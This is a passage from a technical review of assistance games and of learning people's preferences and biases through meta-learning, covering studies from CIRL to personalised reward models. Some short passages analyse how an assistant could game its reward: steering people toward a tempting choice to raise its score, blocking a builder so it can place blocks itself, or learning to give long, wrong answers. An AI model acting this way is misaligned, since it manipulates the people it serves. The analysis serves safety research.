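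Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using the fact that the person already knows θ. If she knows what the robot plans to do, she can work out the value of each of her own actions. The calculation then needs five values for each θ, or fifty in all. Let σ be a plan for the robot, which gives its next action, a^R, and the plan σ′ that it will follow after seeing what she does. The value to her of taking action a^H is

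$$Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta) = R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V_{\sigma'}(s';\theta),$$

and the value of the whole plan is

$$V_\sigma(s;\theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi\big(a^H\mid Q_\sigma(s,\cdot\,;\theta)\big)\,Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta).$$

A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so for her the sum equals that value. The robot averages V over its beliefs about θ and follows the plan with the highest average.

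The update is "generalised" because π can be any known rule that turns Q-values into choice probabilities. It covers a noisily rational person, or one who takes the wrong turn 30% of the time whatever is at stake. As it stands, it doesn't cover someone who misjudges the Q-values, such as a person who is short-sighted or has an illusion of control, because the value that drives her choice differs from the value she ends up with. We could extend the update by calculating both values. For a walker who looks two steps ahead, the robot would use a two-step calculation to predict her choice and a full calculation to evaluate the result.

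A robot that doesn't know a person's bias can treat it as another hidden part of the state, alongside θ, which represents what she wants. Her actions would depend on both, but her rewards would still depend only on θ. The robot's starting probabilities for her bias would come from a prior over planners learned from other people.

The update still requires the person to know how the robot will respond to everything she might do, because her Q-values depend on the robot's plan. Someone who has just met the robot doesn't know this. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, this kind of planning is also still too slow to do while helping.

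### Training with a partner who knows the goal

Researchers can train a network to play the game with a simulated partner who stands in for the person, instead of solving the game. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) did this in *Training an Interactive Helper*, using a row of five squares. Two kinds of object appear at the ends of the row. Collecting one kind earns a point and collecting the other loses a point, but only the partner knows which is which. The partner also loses 0.1 points whenever it moves.

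Both agents are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Training changes their weights only between games, so during a game the helper has to work out the goal by updating its memory. This is meta-learning, with the memory updates as the inner loop and the training as the outer loop.

Alone, the partner made about 29 moves per game and scored 5.99 out of an expected maximum of 10. With the helper, it made about four moves and the pair scored 9.29. They had developed a code in which the partner collected the first object if it was good and stayed still if it was bad, in which case the helper concluded that the other kind must be good. After that, the partner left the work to the helper, even waiting for it to cross the row when a good object was right beside the partner.

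A person wouldn't know this code, so if she stood still because she was distracted, the helper could spend the game collecting the wrong objects. The partner's waiting also shows that help can change the evidence about what a person wants. A robot that had only watched people act alone would see someone ignore an object beside her and conclude that she didn't want it.

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), an assistant and its partner, called the principal, have ten steps to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. When the principal was penalized for moving, the pair scored 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.0 when the assistant also knew the goal. With an assistant that had no memory, the pair scored only 2.0.

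The agents also learned to exchange information. When each could see only one square in every direction, the assistant followed the principal until the principal did something that revealed the goal. In another version, the assistant already knew the goal in half the games, but the principal couldn't tell which games those were. When the assistant didn't know the goal, it stepped into the principal's view, and the principal responded by moving closer to the object if it was worth collecting.

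The team then replaced the principal with real people. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone, collecting either lemons or plums. Their average score was 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant improvement. The same assistants scored 4.6 with the principals they had trained with.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, so Woodward and colleagues concluded that the assistants coordinated with people as well as with their usual partners but sometimes misread what people wanted. This comparison slightly favors the assistants, because excluding the failures may also exclude the harder layouts. The researchers attribute the misreadings to co-adaptation, in which two agents that train together come to rely on habits that nobody else shares. In one of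 the earlier experiments, each pair tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. They suggest training each assistant with a population of partners.

The principals in these experiments differed in their goals but not in their biases. Each was trained to earn the highest joint reward, and the only mistakes the assistants encountered were occasional random moves during training. Training with a population of partners would teach an assistant to cope with different codes, but not with a person who takes the nearest fruit because she doesn't look further, unless the population included partners like her.

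### Learning to help by watching

In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper for an agent that doesn't know the helper exists. The agent walks to one of four coloured goals on a seven-by-seven grid with an L-shaped wall. The helper first watches the opening four steps of four earlier walks by the same agent, each on a different grid. It then sees a new grid and decides whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Opening the shortcut carries a penalty of 1, as does each step the agent takes, so the shortcut is worth opening only if it saves enough steps.

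The helper summarises the agent's earlier walks as two numbers and uses them to make its decision. Keurulainen and colleagues compared three ways of training it with several simpler policies:

| Helper | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Decides without seeing earlier walks | −4.82 |
| Sees earlier walks, learns only from the final score | −4.66 |
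| First learns to predict the agent's actions | −4.59 |
| First learns to predict the agent's goal, from labels | −4.59 |
| Knows the agent's goal | −4.48 |

With either kind of preliminary training, watching the agent let the helper close about two-thirds of the gap between a helper that knew nothing about the agent and one that knew its goal. Learning to predict actions worked as well as learning from labelled goals. This is encouraging because recordings of people's actions are much easier to obtain than records of what they wanted.

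But the helper worked with only four agents, which differed only in their goals, so whatever helped it predict an agent's actions also identified that agent's goal. If some agents had been short-sighted, the two numbers would have had to encode that as well, and action prediction alone wouldn't have separated it from their goals. The final training would have helped, because it rewarded the helper when the agent reached its true goal, but a helper for real people has no such reward. The results also come from the same four agents that the helper trained with, so they don't show that it could adapt to a new one. Keurulainen and colleagues mention that a helper could also learn to predict skill, randomness and memory, but they didn't vary these.

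### Building a house without the plans

All of these games have a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* introduces a game based on Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct action and loses a point for each incorrect one. The houses come from an existing collection of houses built by people, with some held out for testing.

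The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward. The standard version learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks an assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learns to stop placing them. The best of many modified versions built only 7% of the house.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains one recurrent network to do four jobs:

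- It suggests actions for the assistant.
- It estimates how many points the pair will earn from here.
- It predicts the person's next action.
- It gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house.

The assistant uses the last two predictions to simulate what might happen. If it assigns a 70% probability to a position needing brick, placing brick there has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Below 50%, the expected score is negative, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. A simulated person working alone built 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant's help, the total rose to 80% and the person took 158 actions.

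### Eight models of the builder

Training an assistant like this requires a simulated person, and the team compared eight. Two tried to earn the highest score, one trained with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus a bonus for randomness, which approximates noisy rationality. Three imitated real people, one using recordings of games played alone, one using games played with an expert human assistant, and one using both. The last three, called piKL models, added planning to the imitators, so that they looked for high-scoring actions among those a person might plausibly take.

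Five people played the 18 recorded games. The team tested how well each model predicted real people's actions, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better), and how quickly the model built a house alone.

| Simulated person | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with assistant | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% |
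| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% |
| Imitation, games with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% |
| piKL, games with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% |

The noisily rational model, PPO, predicted people very poorly. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, PPO did worse than guessing evenly among 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9. The imitators predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulated. Adding planning brought their speed close to real people's and made their predictions only slightly worse.

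The table also gives a rough measure of how much people change their behaviour when they have help. On games with an assistant, the imitator trained only on solo games scored 2.15, while the one trained on games with an assistant scored 2.06. Having an assistant seems to have changed people's behaviour only a little in this task, although nine games of each kind is a small sample.

The team then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the piKL models performed best, and those trained with the two models designed only to score well performed worst. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or noisily rational.

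The poor results have at least two likely explanations. An assistant trained with a partner who almost never places a wrong block learns to treat every block as a reliable clue to the plan, so it may copy a real builder's mistakes. A partner who finishes four-fifths of the house in three minutes also leaves the assistant little to do, so it gets little practice with the long stretches when a real person has built a quarter of the house and could use help. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also somewhat favours the other models, because six of the eight simulated people came from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with one of those six had in effect already worked with most of its test partners.

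The test with real people used an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human assistant, and with a network trained to imitate the expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating network and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

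These simulated people came closer to varying in bias than those in the earlier work. The imitators have a memory, and the team notes that a model with memory can represent a mixture of people with different skills. Because the team chose the houses, it knew what everyone was trying to build, so the models could learn people's mistakes as mistakes. This is the known-reward assumption that Shah and colleagues made in 2019, applied to real people. But five people are too few to show how biases vary in a population, and the experiments didn't test whether the assistant treats a careless builder differently from a careful one.

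### What recent theory asks of the person

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a person and an assistant play the same short game many times. In each round, the person has a goal, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her goal, and responds. Both then see the reward they earned, which is between 0 and 1.

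The person and the assistant have to agree on what her actions mean. Her actions are like buttons, and the assistant chooses what each one does. If she has more wants than buttons, the assistant can at best choose functions that together satisfy as many of her wants as possible. This resembles a well-known covering problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

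They also give algorithms that reach 63%, minus a loss that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The person's algorithm works out a good meaning for every button from what she has wanted so far and acts accordingly. It rarely changes the meanings, because either the person or the assistant has to be steady for the other to adapt. The assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error what to do after each button, and keeps adjusting in case the meanings have changed. The total loss is at most the loss from choosing imperfect meanings plus the loss while the assistant catches up after each change.

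A person who followed this algorithm would be far more systematic than any real user. The assistant also needs to see the reward after every round, so the theory avoids the problem of telling a bias from a preference. The theory allows the person's wants to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits if her wants can change in response to the assistant.

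The guarantee also takes a very long time to become useful. After T rounds, the loss is at most proportional to M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4} T^{3/4} log(M_A T), plus a smaller term, where M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions available to the person and the assistant. With five actions each, and taking the unknown constant as 1, the bound is uninformative until they have played more than a trillion rounds. The algorithms may learn much faster in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee adaptation within a few interactions. If the pair agree on a code beforehand, the main part of the loss grows only with the square root of T.

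*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies the opposite case, in which a single action is enough. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and have already put one block on top of another. They can complete shape A by adding two blocks at the side, or shape B by adding one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

If she wants A, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants B, she can start with either position. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes she doesn't care which, so when it sees a block at the side, it doubles the odds that she wants A. If it started with b as the probability of A, it ends with

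$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When b is 0.2, this is only a third, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side and still builds B. She can't get shape A whatever she does, even though neither of them has made a mistake.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects her to be teaching it. Someone who wants B and knows how the ordinary robot learns would put her block on top, because that rules out A. The new robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one block, whatever it believed before, and she can get either shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this approach gives the best possible result in any game where people can signal each goal like this without losing reward.

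How well it works depends on how closely the person resembles this teacher. Suppose again that b is 0.2, and that the calculation assumes a moderately random ordinary robot. A block at the side then raises the probability of A to about 53% if the person's β is 3. If β is 1, the probability rises only to 31%, and the second robot would still build B.

The fully confident version has a different weakness. Suppose 80% of people want B and, because they aren't trying to teach the robot, half of them start at the side. The robot assumes these people want A, so it builds the wrong shape for 40% of all users. The ordinary robot fails only the 20% who want A. Lazarski and Fisac answer such concerns by arguing that a robot which responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control, however accurate its model is. People who want B can learn to start on top, while people who want A can't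 get it from the ordinary robot whatever they do. This argument is good for someone who uses the robot every day and notices what went wrong, but weaker for a first meeting or for someone who starts at the side out of habit.

Another approach doesn't infer the person's goal. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, give an algorithm for a helper that sees only the other agent's actions. The helper never learns the cost they are both trying to reduce, or whether it has gone up or down. They prove that repeated interaction still leads to the best policies, provided that the cost changes smoothly and has no flat spots or local minima away from its lowest point. The algorithm also converged in experiments with people and with a simulated agent balancing a pole on a cart.

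This removes the need to choose a reward function, but bias remains a problem. If a person consistently gives in to a temptation, a helper that learns only from her actions will presumably help her give in to it.

### Steering the person

A wrong model of someone's bias can do more harm in an assistance game than in IRL, because the robot acts on its mistake and then learns from the result. The robot that ordered lunch at once never saw the woman point at the menu, so she had no chance to correct it if it was wrong about her weakness for doughnuts.

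A robot with the right human model can't expect to push its own beliefs in any particular direction. Averaged over everything she might do, its belief after seeing her act equals its belief beforehand:

$$\sum_{a} P(a)\,P(\theta\mid a) = P(\theta).$$

This is true whichever question the robot asks. But if real people don't act with the probabilities P(a) that the robot expects, the average can shift, and the robot's choices affect how much it shifts.

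Suppose half of all people want a salad for lunch and half want a doughnut. Everyone is prone to temptation, but the robot assumes nobody is. It can ask a person for her order the evening before, when people answer correctly 90% of the time, or watch whether she stops at the doughnut shop. As in the earlier example, 90% of people who want a doughnut stop, and so do 80% of those who want a salad, though the robot expects only 10% of the salad group to stop. If the robot asks in the evening, the probability it assigns to a person wanting a doughnut stays at 50% on average. If it watches at the shop, 85% of people stop, and the average rises to 78%.

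Suppose the robot can always get a doughnut but finds a salad only 70% of the time. It gives each lunch a score equal to the probability that it has brought what the person wanted.

| When the robot finds out | Robot's estimate of its success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 77% | 77% |
| At the doughnut shop | 86% | 52% |

A robot that plans with its own human model expects no advantage from the shop, because it predicts that only half of the people will stop and predicts 77% either way. But a robot that learns from experience which method earns the higher score will learn to wait beside the doughnuts, exploiting a temptation that its human model doesn't contain. Armstrong has discussed this kind of problem in CIRL as "biased reward learning".

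A badly chosen reward can have a similar effect. *AssistanceZero* tried to improve PPO by rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but the paper warns that it could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

One remedy is to score the assistant by what the person actually wants. In *AssistanceZero*, the simulated person's goal determines the reward, so misleading her doesn't increase the assistant's reward. A robot trained this way would score 52% at the doughnut shop and learn to ask in the evening. But this works only if the simulated people are prone to temptation. If they aren't, both methods earn the same score in training, and nothing teaches the robot to avoid the shop with real people.

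A robot could also stop when it doesn't understand what it sees. Lazarski and Fisac mention that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw an action that was very unlikely under every goal. This protects against strange behaviour but not against temptation, because a robot that assumes nobody is tempted can explain a woman's stop at a doughnut shop by inferring that she wants a doughnut.

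De Peuter and Kaski's adviser leaves the final decision to the person. This lets her send back a salad she didn't want, but temptation could also make her send back a salad she did want.

The robot can also stay unsure about her bias. In the lunch example, the robot that was certain of her weakness for doughnuts valued waiting at 0.495 and ordered without her. If it instead allowed a 10% chance that she isn't prone to temptation, in which case she would point at the doughnut only 10% of the time when she wanted a salad, waiting would be worth about 0.53. The robot would then let her point, and could begin to learn whether she is prone to temptation. A meta-learned prior would need to preserve this uncertainty.

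## What happens when the users are real people

Most of the learned priors so far came from simulated people, whose designers chose how they would differ. Real people's differences aren't designed, so a prior learned from some people may not suit others. Researchers have tested this in robotics and, more recently, with language models. The results depend on what each system adapted to, because a model can adapt quickly to how someone behaves without learning what they want.

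### Drones and air hockey

*Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments* (Huang, Luo and Liu, 2021) describes a system for people who supervise a team of drones. In the simulation, five drones search an earthquake site for victims. Some supervisors want a fast search, while others want the drones to stay well clear of buildings. A neural network estimates the speed, height, spacing and distance from obstacles that a supervisor prefers. When the supervisor asks for more or less of one of these, the network adjusts its estimate. Meta-learning gives the network a starting point from which it can adapt to a supervisor after a few corrections.

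A round of corrections lasted 12.6 steps on average with meta-learning and 21.9 without it. But the 20 volunteers in the study mainly helped define three styles of supervision: aggressive, medium and reserved. The network trained on about 20,000 simulated preferences based on these styles. The simulated supervisor asked for a change whenever, and only when, a setting was more than 0.1 away from its preferred value. It never misjudged that distance, so its corrections contained no errors that the system could learn as preferences.

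Moon and Seo (2021), in *Fast User Adaptation for Human Motion Prediction in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used recordings of 20 people playing virtual air hockey with a device that pushed their hand towards a suggested move, which they could follow or resist. The model predicted where the player's hand would be one time step later. Its shared weights represented movements common to most players, and a list of 32 numbers represented each player's own way of moving. For a new player, the model estimated these numbers from 1,000 time steps, or about a minute of play, and refined them in five gradient steps.

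Moon and Seo trained their model on 16 players and tested it on the other four, rotating until they had tested everyone. Its average squared error was 1.045 (all errors here are in units of 10⁻⁵), compared with 1.295 for a model that treated all players alike, 1.268 for that same model after some fine-tuning for each player, and 1.194 for MAML. So what the model learned from some players helped it predict others, but most of what it learned was common to everyone. Assuming that the hand stays still gives an error of 313, and the model that treated everyone alike removed more than 99% of that.

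The 32 numbers describe how a player moves, including any mistakes she makes regularly. If she always swings late, the model will learn to predict a late swing. To help her, a robot also has to account for her goal, which is to hit the puck. That goal is easy to assume in air hockey, but a person's goal is harder to assume in tasks where people want different things.

### Learning people's tastes in text

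Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, a network that scores possible responses. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. If r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the usual formula for the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big)}.$$

Reward modeling uses noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. It is therefore a form of IRL, and it also treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

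Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply meta-learning to reward models. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each user i a mixture of shared scoring functions,

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\varphi_k(x,y).$$

The inner loop takes one step to fit the weights w to a new user's choices. The outer loop improves the starting weights and the scoring functions and gives more weight to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. The main experiments used only two scoring functions.

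Cai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real choices. PRISM contains conversations with language models, and they used data from 1,287 of its users, who averaged six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains choices between summaries of online posts, and they used data from 40 annotators. They trained the model on half of the people, then gave it some choices from each of the others and tested it on the rest of that person's choices. The table gives the average accuracy for these new people over 20 random splits. The two Reddit columns differ in how many choices each person in the training half supplied.

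| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Personal weights without meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Written description of each user (SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned) | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older text features | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer text features | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

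Cai and colleagues highlight the version in the last row, but most of the competing methods appear to use the older text features. With those features, their method beats a single reward model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit. On PRISM, learning each person's weights without meta-learning did worse than not personalising at all, so a learned starting point seems to help when people supply little data.

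Some of the advantage may come from a better shared model rather than from adaptation. With only one scoring function, a user's weight just scales the scores, so every user gets the same ranking of responses unless their weights differ in sign. Yet Cai and colleagues found that going from one function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made little difference. But the method predicted new users better when it had more of their choices, which suggests that adaptation helps. A more direct test would adapt the model to one person's choices and check whether it then predicts her choices better than someone else's.

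### Instructions that did not transfer

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, included a control of this kind. They left the weights of a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, unchanged and tried to learn a better instruction for it. The instruction tells the model how to turn a person's history into a short profile, which the model then uses to predict her next judgement. Their method, MUSE, works as follows:

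1. Start with an instruction written by hand.
2. Use it to write profiles for some of the training users, and test the predictions.
3. Show the language model its mistakes and ask it to write a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it does no worse on those users.
5. After many rounds, choose the instruction that works best for a separate group of users.

The study used 40 people for training, 30 for choosing the instruction and 200 for the final test. In one task, the model predicted which of 15 categories a person would assign to a news article. In the other, it predicted how many stars, from one to five, a person would give in a product review.

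The researchers also ran a control in which they shuffled the training histories between people, so MUSE wrote each person's profile from someone else's history. An instruction learned this way can't have benefited from matching people to their own histories.

| What the model received | News, accuracy | Reviews, average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| A profile of a random other person | 66.5% | 0.565 |
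| Her profile, using the original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Her profile, using the learned instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Her profile, using the instruction learned from mixed-up histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| Twenty relevant items from her history | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The profiles helped, but learning a better instruction for writing them didn't. The differences between the three instructions were not statistically significant. For reviews, giving the model 20 of the person's past reviews worked much better than any profile. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a short profile loses details such as how strictly someone rates.

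They also argue that MUSE could never have learned to adapt to people, because the score it optimizes doesn't depend on whose history it uses. Their evidence for this is weaker. With the learned instruction, the model was right 83.3% of the time when it used people's own histories and 80.0% when it used other people's. This test used two questions for each of 30 people, so the difference is two answers out of 60, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to almost +12 points. In the larger test, a profile from a standard hand-written instruction gave an accuracy of 74.5%, eight points more than a random person's profile, and an effect of that size is within the interval. The right history may well affect the score, but the test had too few people to show it.

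The two language-model studies don't necessarily conflict. Byrne and colleagues' confidence interval for the news task runs from 6.5 points worse than the original instruction to 4.5 points better. Their experiment would probably not have detected the gain of about one point that Cai and colleagues found.

Differences in method could also matter. Meta Reward Modeling starts with random weights and uses gradients to train both the scoring functions and the starting point. MUSE can only reword an instruction, and its first instruction was already good. The language model also adapts to examples in its prompt without further training, so a better instruction has less to add. The number of training users alone doesn't explain the difference, since Cai and colleagues trained on only 20 people in the Reddit experiments, though each supplied at least 100 choices. Byrne and colleagues say their conclusions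 don't cover gradient-based methods.

### When an error becomes a taste

Even a large gain in accuracy wouldn't show that these systems had learned what people want. Suppose a student is choosing between a language model's explanations of her homework. She wants a correct one but can't easily check, so she tends to choose whichever looks more thorough. When a long explanation is wrong and a short one is right, she chooses the long one 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reward model can reproduce this only by scoring the long explanation about 1.4 higher, since e^1.4 is about 4. It then correctly predicts most of her later choices, and a language model trained on its scores gives her long, wrong explanations.

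A prior learned from many such students would make the problem worse, as would a prior learned from people who mostly give in to doughnuts. It would start with a high weight on length, so a new student who checks her explanations carefully would get long, wrong ones until she had made enough choices to change that weight.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can reinforce people's biases. Their method also pays extra attention to users who are hard to predict, whom they describe as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". This should help users with unusual tastes, but users who choose carelessly get the same attention because the method can't distinguish between the two.

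### Giving biased choices less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to identify mistaken choices before the reward model learns from them. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. People must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

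A second language model acts as a judge. It looks at the question, the possible answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The method then gives that choice its own β,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)},$$

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. If the judge puts the probability of bias at 0.2, β is 0.998, and if it puts it at 0.6, β is 0.002. In practice, the method keeps choices that look sound and ignores most of those that look biased.

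In most of the experiments, the biased answer was chosen three times out of four. If every choice has the same β, the reward model learns to prefer the biased answer, and changing β only changes how far apart the scores are. The correct answer scores higher if the β for biased choices is less than a third of the β for correct choices, because three biased choices then count for less than one correct choice.

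Adjusting β worked well in the larger experiment, which covered 29 kinds of bias. The original language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 1.8% after training with a fixed β, but rose to 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. The benefit depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

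Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for every answer to a question likely to cause bias. In their smaller experiment, this got 9.4% of answers right, about the same as a fixed β, while judging the chosen answer instead got 54.6% right. If both answers to the Linda question have the same low β, the biased one still outweighs the correct one three to one.

Horter and colleagues simulated the choices in these experiments instead of collecting them from real people. They took questions with a known correct or least biased answer and marked the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases. In the larger experiment, they also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to check whether the judge tended to mistake biased answers for sound ones and vice versa, and reversed its scores if so. Without these labels, a judge that consistently made this mistake would have taught the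 reward model to prefer biased answers.

The method therefore assumes that a choice has a correct answer and that the judge can recognise departures from it. This is reasonable for the Linda puzzle, but less so for many everyday choices. Suppose a woman keeps going to an evening course she has paid for but no longer enjoys. The judge might call this the sunk cost fallacy, one of the biases in the smaller experiment. But she may like to finish what she starts, and a system that gives her choice a low β would ignore something she cares about. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and argue that they intervene only where psychologists have established that people tend to choose badly.

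Lowering β also discards information, because a robot with an accurate model of a person's errors can sometimes learn more from their biased choices than from rational ones, as Chan and colleagues found.

Meta-learning could adapt this method to each person. The judge is given one choice at a time, but a robot that knew the woman had abandoned several other courses she had paid for would have less reason to suspect the sunk cost fallacy. The robot could start with how common each bias is in the population and update that estimate for her. Horter and colleagues note that the best values of θ and k may depend on how prone to bias the people supplying the choices are, but they don't fit these values to individuals.

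### Finding people to learn from

A system that learns a prior over biases needs examples of decisions by many different people. One possible source is the simulated learners that Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. Researchers train these neural networks to solve a family of problems so that they can compare the networks' behaviour with people's.

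Binz and colleagues illustrate this with a biologist who discovers a new species of insect and measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Insect species average 10 cm in length, with a standard deviation of 3 cm between species and 2 cm within each one. Bayes' rule predicts that the next specimen will be about 13.8 cm long, slightly below the average of the three because most species are smaller. A network trained on many simulated species learns to make almost the same prediction, although nobody gives it Bayes' rule.

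A network with less capacity makes mistakes, some of which resemble people's. Binz and colleagues describe work in which Dasgupta and others trained a network with a single hidden unit to reason about probabilities. Like people, it adjusted its estimates too little in response to evidence and neglected base rates. In another study, Binz and others limited how much information a network's weights could contain. The network learned to decide by the most important feature of the options alone when it had information about which feature that was, and to weight all the features equally when it had information only about whether each was good or bad. People used the same shortcuts under the same conditions.

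Such networks could serve as the simulated people in meta-training. The designer wouldn't have to list the biases in advance, because they would arise from the networks' limits. But the designer would still have to choose the problems and the mix of capacities, and limited capacity doesn't obviously explain why someone eats a doughnut she had decided not to eat.

The networks may also have biases that people don't. Binz and colleagues describe experiments by Kumar and others in which people found tasks with simple underlying rules easier than similar tasks without them. The networks did worse on the tasks with rules, even when they had trained only on those. They became more like people after they also learned from people's descriptions of the tasks. Binz and colleagues add that training doesn't always find the best solution, so a network's mistake may reflect a failure of training rather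 than a limit that people share.

Centaur, which Binz and a larger team published in 2025, learns from real people's choices instead. The team fine-tuned a language model on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in nearly all of the experiments. Critics have questioned whether this accuracy makes it a model of human thought, partly because it may predict people's choices from patterns in their earlier ones without using the task instructions as a person would.

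Even if that objection is wrong, Centaur predicts choices without providing a separate reward function and planner, so a robot can't use it directly to predict what someone would have done if she had wanted something else.

Records from many psychology experiments could be more useful, because participants earn points or money under rules the researchers know. The records therefore show how people choose when the reward is at least partly known. But a robot would also need to observe the same person in several tasks, which isn't possible with experiments that give each participant only one.

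### Testing whether a robot has learned what people want

To test whether a robot recovers people's preferences, we can assign payoffs to real people and hide those payoffs from the robot. *AssistanceZero* did something similar by telling people which house to build, but a test of biases would need many more people, as well as tasks chosen to bring out their mistakes.

Suppose several hundred people each play several short games on maps with a red and a blue prize. Each player privately learns how many points each colour is worth to her, and the points become money at the end. The experimenters assign these values at random, so the robot can't guess them from what people usually like. On some maps, one prize is close by and the other is far away, to reveal who plans only a few steps ahead. Other maps have a hazard beside the path, to reveal who underestimates the chance of slipping. Every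 player tries several maps of each kind, and her values change only when a new block of games begins.

For half of the players, the robot sees both their moves and their values, and learns a prior over how people plan. For the other half, it sees only their moves, and it chooses a prize for each player after 5, 10 and 20 games. The experimenters score it on the points the player receives and on how well it predicts her next move.

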